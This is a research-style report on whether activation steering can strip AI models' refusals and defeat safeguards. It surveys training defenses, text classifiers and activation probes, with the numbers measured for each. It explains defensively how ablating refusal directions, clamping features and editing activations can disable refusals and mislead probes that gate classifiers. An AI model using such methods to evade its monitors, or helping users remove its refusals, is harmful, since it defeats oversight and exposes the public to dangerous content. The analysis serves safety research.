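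Large edits can also produce nonsense. A common check is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text and is usually high for garbled text. When Gu and colleagues left out their scaling step, the average perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose from about 890 to more than 620,000. With scaling, it was about 700. But repetitive text is easy to predict, so an answer can have low perplexity without making sense. Schwinn and colleagues found that their attacks lowered perplexity in every model, which could reflect either fluent answers or repetition.

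Judges also make errors. Gu and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 100 answers, and the best matched the human labels 79% of the time. Such errors especially inflate the "any layer" score. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and its mistakes are independent, testing 32 layers would make about 81% of requests look broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* checked four judges against 6,642 human labels on answers from text attacks. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The cases were unusually hard because another judge had already flagged all of them as harmful. But the errors still changed which attack looked best in one comparison, where the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after adjusting for false alarms.

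The corrected rate is the reported rate multiplied by the share of flagged answers that people agree are harmful. If a test reports 80% and people confirm only half of the flagged answers, the corrected rate is 40%. A provider would need its own human labels for this, since the study didn't test steered models. Using several judges may not help, because they sometimes agreed and were still wrong.

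*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that even the same judge can give different results if researchers change its instructions. Hossain and colleagues scored their results with two versions of Souly and colleagues' judge. For Llama 3 8B, the average score across the malicious attacks was 0.85 with one version and 0.76 with the other.

Finally, a compliant answer may not be useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the fine-tuning that made one Qwen model most harmful also cut its general test score from 59% to 18%. A model can also look safer because it is less capable. After the attacks, the smallest Qwen base model scored 0.76 for harm and a much larger one scored 0.84, though they refused about equally often. The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

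Specific and convincing answers can still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues didn't check whether their models' answers were correct, and the human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. Che and colleagues' multiple-choice biology test measures knowledge, but choosing the right option is easier than writing a complete set of instructions. To find out how much help a steered model could give, a provider would need experts to check its answers.

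## Can refusal be trained to survive steering?

Besides using blocklists and filters to restrict what a user can do to a model, a provider can train the model to keep refusing after a user edits its activations. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, all tested on open models. Most work well in the papers that introduced them, but less well when other researchers test them.

### Practicing refusal without the refusal direction

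A model can practice refusing while its refusal direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced a method of this kind, called ReFAT. It repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the model's current refusal direction from a few dozen harmful and harmless requests.
2. Remove that direction from the model's activations on a random share of the harmful requests.
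3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests, with no edit, so that it stays helpful.

After training, the model runs normally.

Ablating the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests makes those averages equal, so the model has to rely on some other sign of harm. Suppose that in a toy model, fraud requests produce the activations (4, 3), weapons requests (4, −3) and harmless requests (1, 0). The harmful requests average (4, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). Ablating it leaves (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 0), and a model that refuses when the first number is above 2 answers everything. Training under ablation could teach the model to refuse when the second number is far from zero in either direction. That rule would survive the ablation, but a user asking about fraud could still defeat it by also subtracting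 3 from the second number.

Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT on 400 harmful requests. It reduced Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful compliance under ablation from 53.3% to 10.4%, the same rate as the original model with no edit. It reduced the rate from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B.

The improvement against text attacks was smaller. On Llama 3, the success rate of GCG, which searches for text to add to a request, fell from 27.1% to 13.3%. The success rate of PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the request, fell from 29.9% to 11.5% on the same model. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts, and a set of human-written jailbreaks rarely worked even on the original model. Llama 3 still answered about 97% of harmless requests that sound risky, but Mistral's rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

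Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed DeepRefusal, a related method that calculates the refusal direction once, before training, and keeps it fixed. During training, it picks each layer with a probability of 50%, then each token within that layer with the same probability, so it removes the refusal component from a given activation about a quarter of the time. Some training answers also open with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, to train the model to switch from a harmful answer to a refusal.

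Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95% across four models and six attacks, but adding up the published rates gives a reduction of about 91%. The two attacks closest to steering ablated either the defended model's own refusal direction or the original model's. The other four were GCG, human-written jailbreaks, CodeAttack (which disguises a request as a programming task) and prefilling (which writes the start of the model's answer for it). Results varied widely by model and attack. Ablating the defended model's own direction succeeded 0.2% of the time on Llama 3 8B, down from 92.5%, but still 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B, down from 90.4%. CodeAttack still worked on Mistral 73.5% of the time.

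On Llama 3, DeepRefusal also resisted ablation of directions built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, including some at right angles to the standard direction. This suggests that it protects more than the single direction used in training. However, training might have changed which directions are most damaging to ablate, and it is unclear whether Xie and colleagues searched for them again afterward.

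The protection increases false refusals. Xie and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 with different ablation probabilities and tested them on 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Ablation probability in training | Harmful compliance rate under ablation | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
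| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Mild training gave almost no protection, and the strongest training made the model refuse half of these harmless requests. The useful range of training strengths was narrow, and a provider would have to find it again for each model.

The two papers disagree about how to choose the direction. When Xie and colleagues changed DeepRefusal to recalculate the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation still worked in 75.8% of attempts on Llama 3. With ReFAT, Yu and colleagues had reduced that rate to 10.4% on the same model. The two teams used different training data and judges, but a gap this large suggests that the defense's success depends on details neither paper has isolated.

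### Training against the worst edit

Latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't assume that a harmful edit lies along the refusal direction. For each harmful request, it searches for the change δ in the activations that does most to prevent a refusal, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway:

minimize over θ: the maximum of L(h + δ; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is high when a refusal is unlikely, and ε limits the length of the change.

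In principle, this covers every edit up to that length. But when Yu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained with LAT, ablation still produced harmful answers to 45.0% of requests, compared with 53.3% for the original. Xie and colleagues measured 91.0% with LAT and 92.5% without it. LAT worked much better against text attacks. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it cut GCG's success rate from 27.1% to 9.1%.

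The limit on edit length might explain the difference. Suppose a toy model refuses when the first number in its activations is above 2, and harmful requests set that number to 4. If training uses only edits up to 1.5 units long, the number never falls below 2.5, so the model always refuses and training has no failures to correct. Ablation removes all 4 units, so the model stops refusing. Raising the limit would expose the model to larger edits during training, but might also make it refuse more harmless requests.

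Circuit breaker training disrupts the model's ability to produce harmful answers instead of strengthening its refusals. It pushes the model's activations on harmful material to right angles with their original values. If an activation was (3, 4), the new one might be (−4, 3), since 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Later layers can't turn the new activations into a useful answer, so the model may refuse or write gibberish. A user who knew both activations in this example could undo the change by adding (7, 1).

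Xie and colleagues found that in Llama 3 trained with circuit breakers, ablating the refusal direction recalculated from the trained model succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Ablating the direction calculated from the original model succeeded 48.0% of the time, which a provider that tested only the recalculated direction would have missed. In Llama 2, ablating even the recalculated direction succeeded 66.0% of the time.

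The damage to other abilities is harder to judge. Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's school mathematics score from 75% to 43%. However, their mathematics and general-knowledge scores for Llama 3 and Mistral with circuit breakers are identical, so one model's pair is probably a copying error.

### Longer refusals

Most models refuse in a few stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this repetition concentrates refusal in one direction. They trained three small models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals, each made up of a neutral overview of the subject, then a statement declining the request, then the reason. To keep the models useful, they also trained them on 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

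The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions before and after ablation, the only attack they tested.

| Model | Ordinary version | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Ablation lowered refusal rates by at most 9.1 percentage points in models trained to give longer refusals, compared with 78 to 80 points in ordinary models. The training itself lowered general-knowledge scores by about 1 point. After ablation, the defended Llama model's score fell another 4.6 points, and 11% of its answers were incoherent. This damage could partly deter people from disabling refusal.

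These refusal rates may be inflated. The judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so a harmless overview with no refusal after it could count as a refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues also compared their models with the original ones, not with models trained on short refusals to the same requests. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra safety training rather than the length of the refusals. They didn't measure false refusals.

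Their explanation is that longer refusals keep harmful and harmless requests further apart inside the model after ablation. The measurements don't fit that explanation well. In Llama 2, the two groups were 83.3 apart after ablation in the ordinary model and 61.0 apart in the defended one, yet the defended model refused far more often.

### Varied openings and stable rank

The first word of a refusal may matter more than its length. Labunets (August 2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how training creates the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. At the last layer, training on the first token r of a refusal pushes an activation in this direction:

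w_r − Wp

Here w_r is the model's vector for the token r, and Wp is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", every push contains the same w_r. Thousands of training examples about different dangers then move activations in nearly the same direction, and a user can remove that direction with one edit.

Labunets measured this concentration with stable rank. Put several activations in a table M, one per row. The stable rank is the sum of all the squared numbers in the table, divided by the part of that sum that lies along the strongest direction:

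sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The σ values, called singular values, measure how much of the table lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. The rows (3, 0) and (3, 0) have a stable rank of 18/18 = 1, because everything lies along one direction. The rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a stable rank of 18/9 = 2. The rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) have a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1, because the second direction contributes little.

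For the opening words, stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the number that use the most common opening. Twelve refusals that all start with "I" have a stable rank of 1. If nine start with "I" and the other three each start differently, it rises only to 12/9, or about 1.3. Four openings used three times each give 12/3 = 4. A few rare alternatives barely change the result, so a developer would need to use different openings about equally often.

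Labunets compared the released OLMo model's activations on 60 harmful requests with its harmless average and found that the stable rank of the differences was only about 1 to 3. To test whether varied refusal openings change this, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions with between 1 and 16 different openings. More openings raised the stable rank and made ablation less effective at similar starting refusal rates. Across training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, which on 40 questions is 22 and 15 lost refusals.

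This could also explain why longer refusals help. A refusal that begins with an overview of phishing starts with different words from one that begins with an overview of shoplifting, so Abu Shairah and colleagues may have varied the openings unintentionally. But Labunets tested only one small model and one kind of edit, the removal of a single direction. A user who could remove several directions might still succeed, and Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense.

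### Matching activations on disguised requests

Activation consistency training (ACT) uses a plainly worded harmful request to teach a model how to process a disguised version of it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (May 2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied it to five open reasoning models. They compared activations at the few formatting tokens that come after both versions of the request, just before the model starts to reason. The training minimizes the squared difference, added up over these tokens and all layers:

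‖h(disguised request, new model) − h(plain request, original model)‖²

If the plain request produced the values (4, 1, 2) inside the model and the disguised one produced (1, 3, 2), the squared difference would be 9 + 4 + 0 = 13. As training brings this difference toward zero, the model comes to represent the disguised request like the plain one, and then refuses it too.

About 100 pairs of harmful requests were enough to cut the success rate of fixed jailbreaks to 4% or less in four of the five models. Shah and colleagues also trained an attacking model against each defended one. It broke the undefended models nearly every time, but its success rate fell almost to zero against three of the models with ACT. On a general-knowledge test, the defended models scored at most a few points lower than the originals.

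ACT also remained effective when Shah and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with one that argued for complying. This helps against steering, which can also change the chain of thought.

But training the model to resist text attacks did not protect it against steering. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the defended and original models' activations to get one direction per layer. Subtracting these directions from the defended Qwen 3 8B had little effect at low strength, but at high strength the model complied with most jailbreaks. The training had apparently added something close to a new refusal direction, which an edit could remove like the old one. Customers who can't read activations couldn't calculate this direction the same way, but they might still find a vector that overlaps with it.

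### When other researchers retune the attacks

In the largest comparison of these defenses, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (*INSEP*, November 2026) ran five attacks on eight open models with up to 14 billion weights. Four were versions of directional ablation made permanent by editing the weights, and the fifth was prefilling.

The paper also introduces a defense, INSEP, which makes the refusal direction hard to calculate in the first place. It measures how much of the direction each request's activation contains, then trains the model to reduce this ratio:

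d = (difference between the harmful and harmless averages)² / (sum of the two groups' variances)

Suppose two harmful requests contain 4 and 6 units of the refusal direction, and two harmless ones contain 0 and 2. The averages are 5 and 1, and each variance is 1, so d = 16/2 = 8. If training changes the values to 1 and 5 for the harmful requests and 0 and 4 for the harmless ones, the averages are 3 and 2, each variance is 4, and d falls to 1/8. An attacker who subtracts the averages now learns little. Other training terms preserve the model's original refusals and helpful answers, so the model has to base its refusals on something else.

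The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B. Harm scores range from 0 to 1 on Souly and colleagues' scale. The self-tuning attack sets its layer, strength and number of directions separately for each model.

| Defense | Harm after standard ablation | Harm after self-tuning attack | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5.1% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 3.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 5.0% |
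| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 8.1% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 6.4% |

ReFAT and circuit breakers barely helped. LAT gave some protection against standard ablation but none against the self-tuning attack. On another model, Llama 3.2 1B, LAT reduced harm almost to zero but made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests. These results agree with Hossain and colleagues' finding that a defense can look strong until someone tunes the attack.

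The comparison probably favors INSEP. Brugere and colleagues ran the other defenses at their published settings, which their inventors had chosen for other models. When they searched for better settings, most of the defenses they retuned improved substantially. The attacks also calculated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimizing against the defended model. They also left out DeepRefusal and longer refusals.

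None of the papers on these defenses tested them against random vectors or the harmless-looking SAE features that weakened refusal in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. The papers' results show how well a model withstands removal of refusal directions, which is only one of the edits a steering interface might allow.

### Removing the dangerous knowledge

Even INSEP left the underlying knowledge in place. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.72 for harm with INSEP and 0.73 without it. Steering users can't fine-tune the model, but the knowledge would still be there if they found another way around its refusals. A developer can avoid relying on refusal by removing dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Che and colleagues found that training a finished model to forget, by contrast, could leave most of the knowledge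 recoverable.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The share of tasks the model completed on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Hacking draws on programming, networking and general problem-solving, which a developer would want a model to keep. A capable model can probably use these skills to work out much of the hacking knowledge that was removed, and a user can supply some of the rest in the prompt. Removing knowledge might work better for a subject that depends on a few specialized facts, but the Kimi result doesn't test that.

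Suppose steering makes a model attempt half of all harmful hacking requests, and the model succeeds at the rate measured in the test. Moonshot's removal of knowledge would lower the share of requests that end in success from about 45% to 41%. Training the model to refuse, so that it attempted 5% of requests instead of 50%, would lower that share to under 5%, but only until someone found an edit that restored compliance. Removing knowledge has the advantage that no edit can simply switch it back on.

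A provider that tries this should measure what capabilities remain in a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise, the model could score low because it declined tasks it was able to do.

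## Do text classifiers still work when the model has been steered?

Blocklists, filters and hardened training are all meant to keep the model refusing. A text classifier can help even when they fail, because editing the main model's activations doesn't change the classifier. If a steered model writes instructions for a weapon, the classifier gets the same input as if anyone else had written them.

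Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, after a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the jailbreaker had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, which doesn't disable the classifiers because they run separately. The same reasoning should apply to steering, which is another way past a model's refusals, but only if the classifier reads text alone, recognizes what a steered model writes, and covers the subject of the request.

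### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these systems. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", which lists in plain language what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow high-school chemistry. A version of Claude without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each rule, and software translates, paraphrases and disguises them so that the classifiers learn to recognize the same content in many forms.

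One classifier reads the request. Another estimates, after every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model's answer is cut off.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype classifier system that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every dangerous question in a subject. No reported jailbreak drew out even half of an unguarded model's detail on every one of the ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product.

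Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public test in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a model guarded by classifiers. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

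### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its request, which makes coded language easier to spot. To save computing power, they added an activation probe that screens every exchange first and passes about 5.5% to the text classifier.

| | 2025 prototype | 2025 practical version | 2026 version |
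|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Main test | Over 3,000 hours of human attacks | Automated jailbreak attempts | 1,736 hours of human attacks, about 198,000 attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |
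| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that rebuilt version is about a third.

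The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the rebuilt older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, attackers would find between three and four on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Skilled attackers have also broken some versions of these systems, so a provider can't treat any classifier as a complete defense.

Later tests by Anthropic and others had similar results. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty program for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, although two attacks worked on particular, simpler tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, the US government and private testers also spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its release, and Anthropic said none had found a universal jailbreak.

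OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That figure measures effort, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's success rates. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside test, better shows why the extra layers matter. It found that the unsteered model occasionally gave potentially hazardous biological information when its API-level safeguards were off. The best models on SecureBio's test refuse over 90% of high-risk requests by combining their own refusals with outside safeguards.

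### Would a classifier recognize a steered model's answers?

The attackers in Anthropic's tests could change only their text, so the published rates don't directly measure how well classifiers protect a steered model. But the chemical-weapons result is fairly close to such a measurement, because the jailbreaks already got past most of Claude's refusals. They succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them, which suggests that the classifiers missed about 5% of the harmful answers Claude produced. Removing refusal completely could raise the 86% to at most 100%. If the classifiers missed the same share of the additional answers, the success rate with classifiers would rise only to about 5.1%.

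Another comparison by Sharma and colleagues supports this. On a sample of human attacks, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and one with safety training 14%. Adding both classifiers cut the rate to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that even the model without safety training gave little harmful information. Still, the classifiers reduced harmful answers to these attacks much more than safety training did.

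This reasoning assumes that steered answers resemble the answers in the test. There is some reason to expect this, because the classifiers learned from harmful answers by a model without safety training, and a model steered away from refusal is similar in that respect. The translations and paraphrases in the training data should also help if steering changes the language or tone. But steering can also change an answer in ways the training data may not cover, such as formatting it as JSON or writing it in a brand's voice.

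Strong steering might make harmful answers easier to catch. Sharma and colleagues found that their answer classifier did better on a set of unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones. They suspect some of these jailbreaks made Claude less capable and made its answers look more suspicious. An edit that damages the model's writing could have the same effect, but a mild edit that leaves the writing fluent would not.

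Harmful "brand identity" answers from a steered model got past Goodfire's text filters, which is a small piece of direct evidence that classifiers can miss steered answers. Goodfire's filters may be much weaker than Anthropic's, but a provider still can't assume its existing classifier will catch such answers. It can test this easily by steering its own model, collecting the harmful answers and counting how many the classifier flags. It can then add the answers it missed to the classifier's training data.

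A jailbreak against a guarded model has to get the model to answer and avoid detection by the classifier. If steering has already disabled refusal, the wording only has to avoid detection, which may be easier. But disguising a request can still reduce the accuracy of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions with two kinds of disguise, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A user who leaves the request plain avoids that loss, but plain requests are the easiest for the classifier to detect.

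#### Answers that start with a disclaimer

A disclaimer at the start of a steered answer would fool a classifier that checked only the opening, but Anthropic's answer classifier keeps reading. By the end of its training, its estimate at token t is the highest score so far:

p(t) = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

Suppose the scores at four points in an answer are 0.05, 0.03, 0.40 and 0.92, and the threshold is 0.8. The classifier stops the answer at the fourth point, even though the opening was harmless. A classifier that averaged the scores would get 0.35 and let the whole answer through.

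The probe in the 2026 system has a similar feature. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so a simple training method would teach the probe that a harmless disclaimer is itself a sign of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t a weight that depends on the probe's score there, z_t:

weight of t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

For scores of −3, −3 and 4, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%, so the "harmful" label affects almost only the last position. The probe can still score the opening as harmless. In practice, each score is an average over 16 tokens, which stops one odd token from triggering a block.

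A classifier may still stop a harmful answer too late. Sharma and colleagues found that in about 1.2% of all jailbreak attempts, the text users would have seen before the cutoff was already harmful. A software error in the prototype also let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A steering interface creates new opportunities for such errors. For instance, if it shows a normal answer and a steered one side by side, the provider has to check both.

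### Harms that classifiers leave out

A classifier can't block a harmful answer on a subject it doesn't cover. Developers trained the chemical-weapons classifier to allow content about other crimes. The list of allowed content includes making a phishing scam, counterfeiting money and planning an assassination, alongside gardening advice and workout plans. Those examples helped the classifier learn the exact limits of the chemical-weapons category, and leaving them out made it less accurate.

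Anthropic has since added classifiers for cybersecurity. The ones on Fable 5 should block ransomware, other malicious software and attacks on infrastructure. But Anthropic says they don't cover general financial crime, or fraud and scams that don't involve malicious software. It says separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, but doesn't specify which.

This gap matters because fraud is one of the subjects where steering has worked best, both in Korznikov and colleagues' random-steering tests and with Claude's scam-email feature. The model's own refusal may be the main safeguard against such requests, and steering can remove it.

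A provider could cover more subjects or block more requests within each one, but this would also block more harmless requests. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. A more precise version in August cut these transfers by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but the system still transfers questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. In 2025, the chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level test and 1.5% of those in an easier one.

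Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". A provider might accept a much wider margin for steered requests than for ordinary ones. Blocking questions about viruses would rarely hinder someone studying how a model represents politeness, though it would hinder a toxicologist much more. If the provider passes blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, it should also drop the user's edit before that model answers.

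A provider can replace a classifier more quickly than it can retrain the main model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), although it also flagged more harmless coding requests. A provider could respond the same way if it found that its classifier missed some steered answers.

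### Activation probes read what the user can edit

An activation probe does a similar job to a text classifier but reads the main model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds the results and adds a constant b:

score = w·h + b

A probe reads activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs fewer than a million arithmetic operations per token, while a small text classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. Their best probe was nearly as accurate as a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5.

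Steering can disable a probe as well as refusal, because it edits the residual stream, which probes usually take as input. In the earlier toy model, a harmful request produces the activation (4, 1, 2), and the model refuses if the first number is greater than 2. Suppose a probe has the weights (2, 0, 0) and the constant −5, and flags any score above 0. It gives this request a score of 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 and flags it. If a user subtracts 3 from the first number, the activation becomes (1, 1, 2) and the score falls to −3, so the model no longer refuses the request and the probe no longer flags it.

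Anthropic lists resistance to manipulation as an advantage of probes, because an attacker may trick the model's output but "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". That is reasonable when customers can send only text, but a steering interface lets them change those representations directly.

In the 2026 system, a misled probe could also weaken the text classifier behind it, because the text classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe passes to it. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weights are equal and the system blocks any combined score above 0. If the probe gives 4 and the text classifier gives 3, the average is 3.5 and the system blocks the answer. If steering lowers the probe's score to −4, the text classifier never receives the exchange. Even if it did and again gave 3, the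 average would be −0.5 and the answer would get through.

So a provider that adds steering to such a system can't rely on that system's published results. It should send every steered exchange to the text classifier and let that classifier block an answer on its own. OpenAI's first stage may be less exposed to steering. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a fast text monitor checks every GPT-5.6 conversation for biology and cybersecurity, and a second model judges the ones it flags. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read activations and can pause an answer while another check runs. Steering could prevent that pause, but it shouldn't affect a monitor that reads only text.

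Steering won't mislead every probe. Because a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal, a probe for harmfulness might still work after an edit aimed at refusal. Each layer also depends only on the ones before it, so an edit at layer 20 can't change layers 1 to 19 except through the words the model then writes. A probe that reads only those earlier layers would be safe from direct editing, but it would probably be less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by reading all layers, and their probe was consistently worse with fewer.

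Probes that read SAE features are more obviously vulnerable, because users may be able to steer the same features the probes read. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on Claude's features to detect requests about biological weapons. In preliminary tests, these did better on translated and encoded text than probes that read raw activations. But if a classifier relies on a feature for dangerous pathogens and the steering catalogue includes that feature, a user could clamp it to zero.

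### Running the probe without the edit

The provider can solve this problem by running the request and the steered model's answer through an unsteered copy of the model, then applying the probe to the copy's activations. The user's edit is not applied to the copy, so it can affect the probe only by changing the answer.

In the toy example, the steered model's activation is (1, 1, 2), but the unsteered copy still produces (4, 1, 2) when it reads the request. The probe gives that activation a score of 3 and flags it. A real copy's activations would also depend on the answer it reads, but nobody could steer them directly.

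This arrangement also matches how Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe, on the activations of an unedited model reading existing exchanges. The accuracy they measured should therefore carry over better to an unsteered copy than to a steered model. The copy works as another text classifier, and it is useful because they found that their probe and text classifiers tended to make different mistakes.

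The second pass removes most of the probe's cost advantage. Using the same rule of two operations per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 billion operations to read one token. That is nearly seven times as much as the small text classifier needs, and roughly doubles the computation for each steered answer. A provider can reduce this in several ways:

- It can reuse the layers before the edit, which are identical in both passes. If the edit happens halfway through the model, the second pass needs only the remaining half, or about 27 billion operations per token.
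- It can check the answer in blocks. A model has to write tokens one at a time, but it can read 50 existing tokens together, which uses the hardware more efficiently.
- It needs the second pass only for steered requests. If these make up 1% of all computing, doubling their cost adds 1% to the total.

Subtracting the edit's effect from the probe's score would take less compute but be less reliable. At the edited layer, adding δ to the activation changes the score by exactly w·δ, which the provider can calculate because it knows both w and δ. In the toy example, w·δ is 2 × (−3) = −6, and subtracting this from the steered score of −3 gives the original 3. Later layers transform the edit in ways this subtraction can't undo, so it works only for a probe that reads no layers after the edited one.

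### What the layers add up to

For a harmful answer to reach the user, the model has to comply and the classifiers have to miss the answer. If the model complies with probability c and the classifiers miss a share m of its harmful answers, the probability that one attempt gets through is c × m. Over n independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − c × m)ⁿ

Suppose steering makes a model comply half the time and the classifiers miss 5% of its harmful answers. Each attempt then has a 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% chance of getting a harmful answer past the classifiers, and 100 attempts have about a 92% chance of doing so at least once. The table varies these illustrative numbers.

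| Situation | Model complies | Classifiers miss | One attempt gets through | At least one of 100 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal mostly intact | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Refusal weakened by steering | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 92% |
| Same, with better classifiers | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 22% |
| Same, on a subject the classifiers ignore | 50% | 100% | 50% | Nearly 100% |

The classifiers make a large difference in the second row, since half of all single attempts would succeed without them. But they can't fully replace the refusal that steering removed.

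Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats the same request may get nearly the same answer, which the classifier catches each time, so 92% could be too high. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than that. Steering could also raise the miss rate. If classifiers miss 5% of ordinary harmful answers but 20% of steered ones, each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through instead of 2.5%.

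A single harmful answer may also be of limited use if a task has many steps, though it might be enough for a scam email. Sharma and colleagues consider a process in which every step requires help from the model. They assume that a person completes each step 95% of the time with an unguarded model. With a guarded model, they assume the person gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, which lowers the success rate per step to 77%. The chance of completing ten steps would then fall from about 60% to 7%. They present this as an illustration, and it doesn't account for asking again after a failed step.

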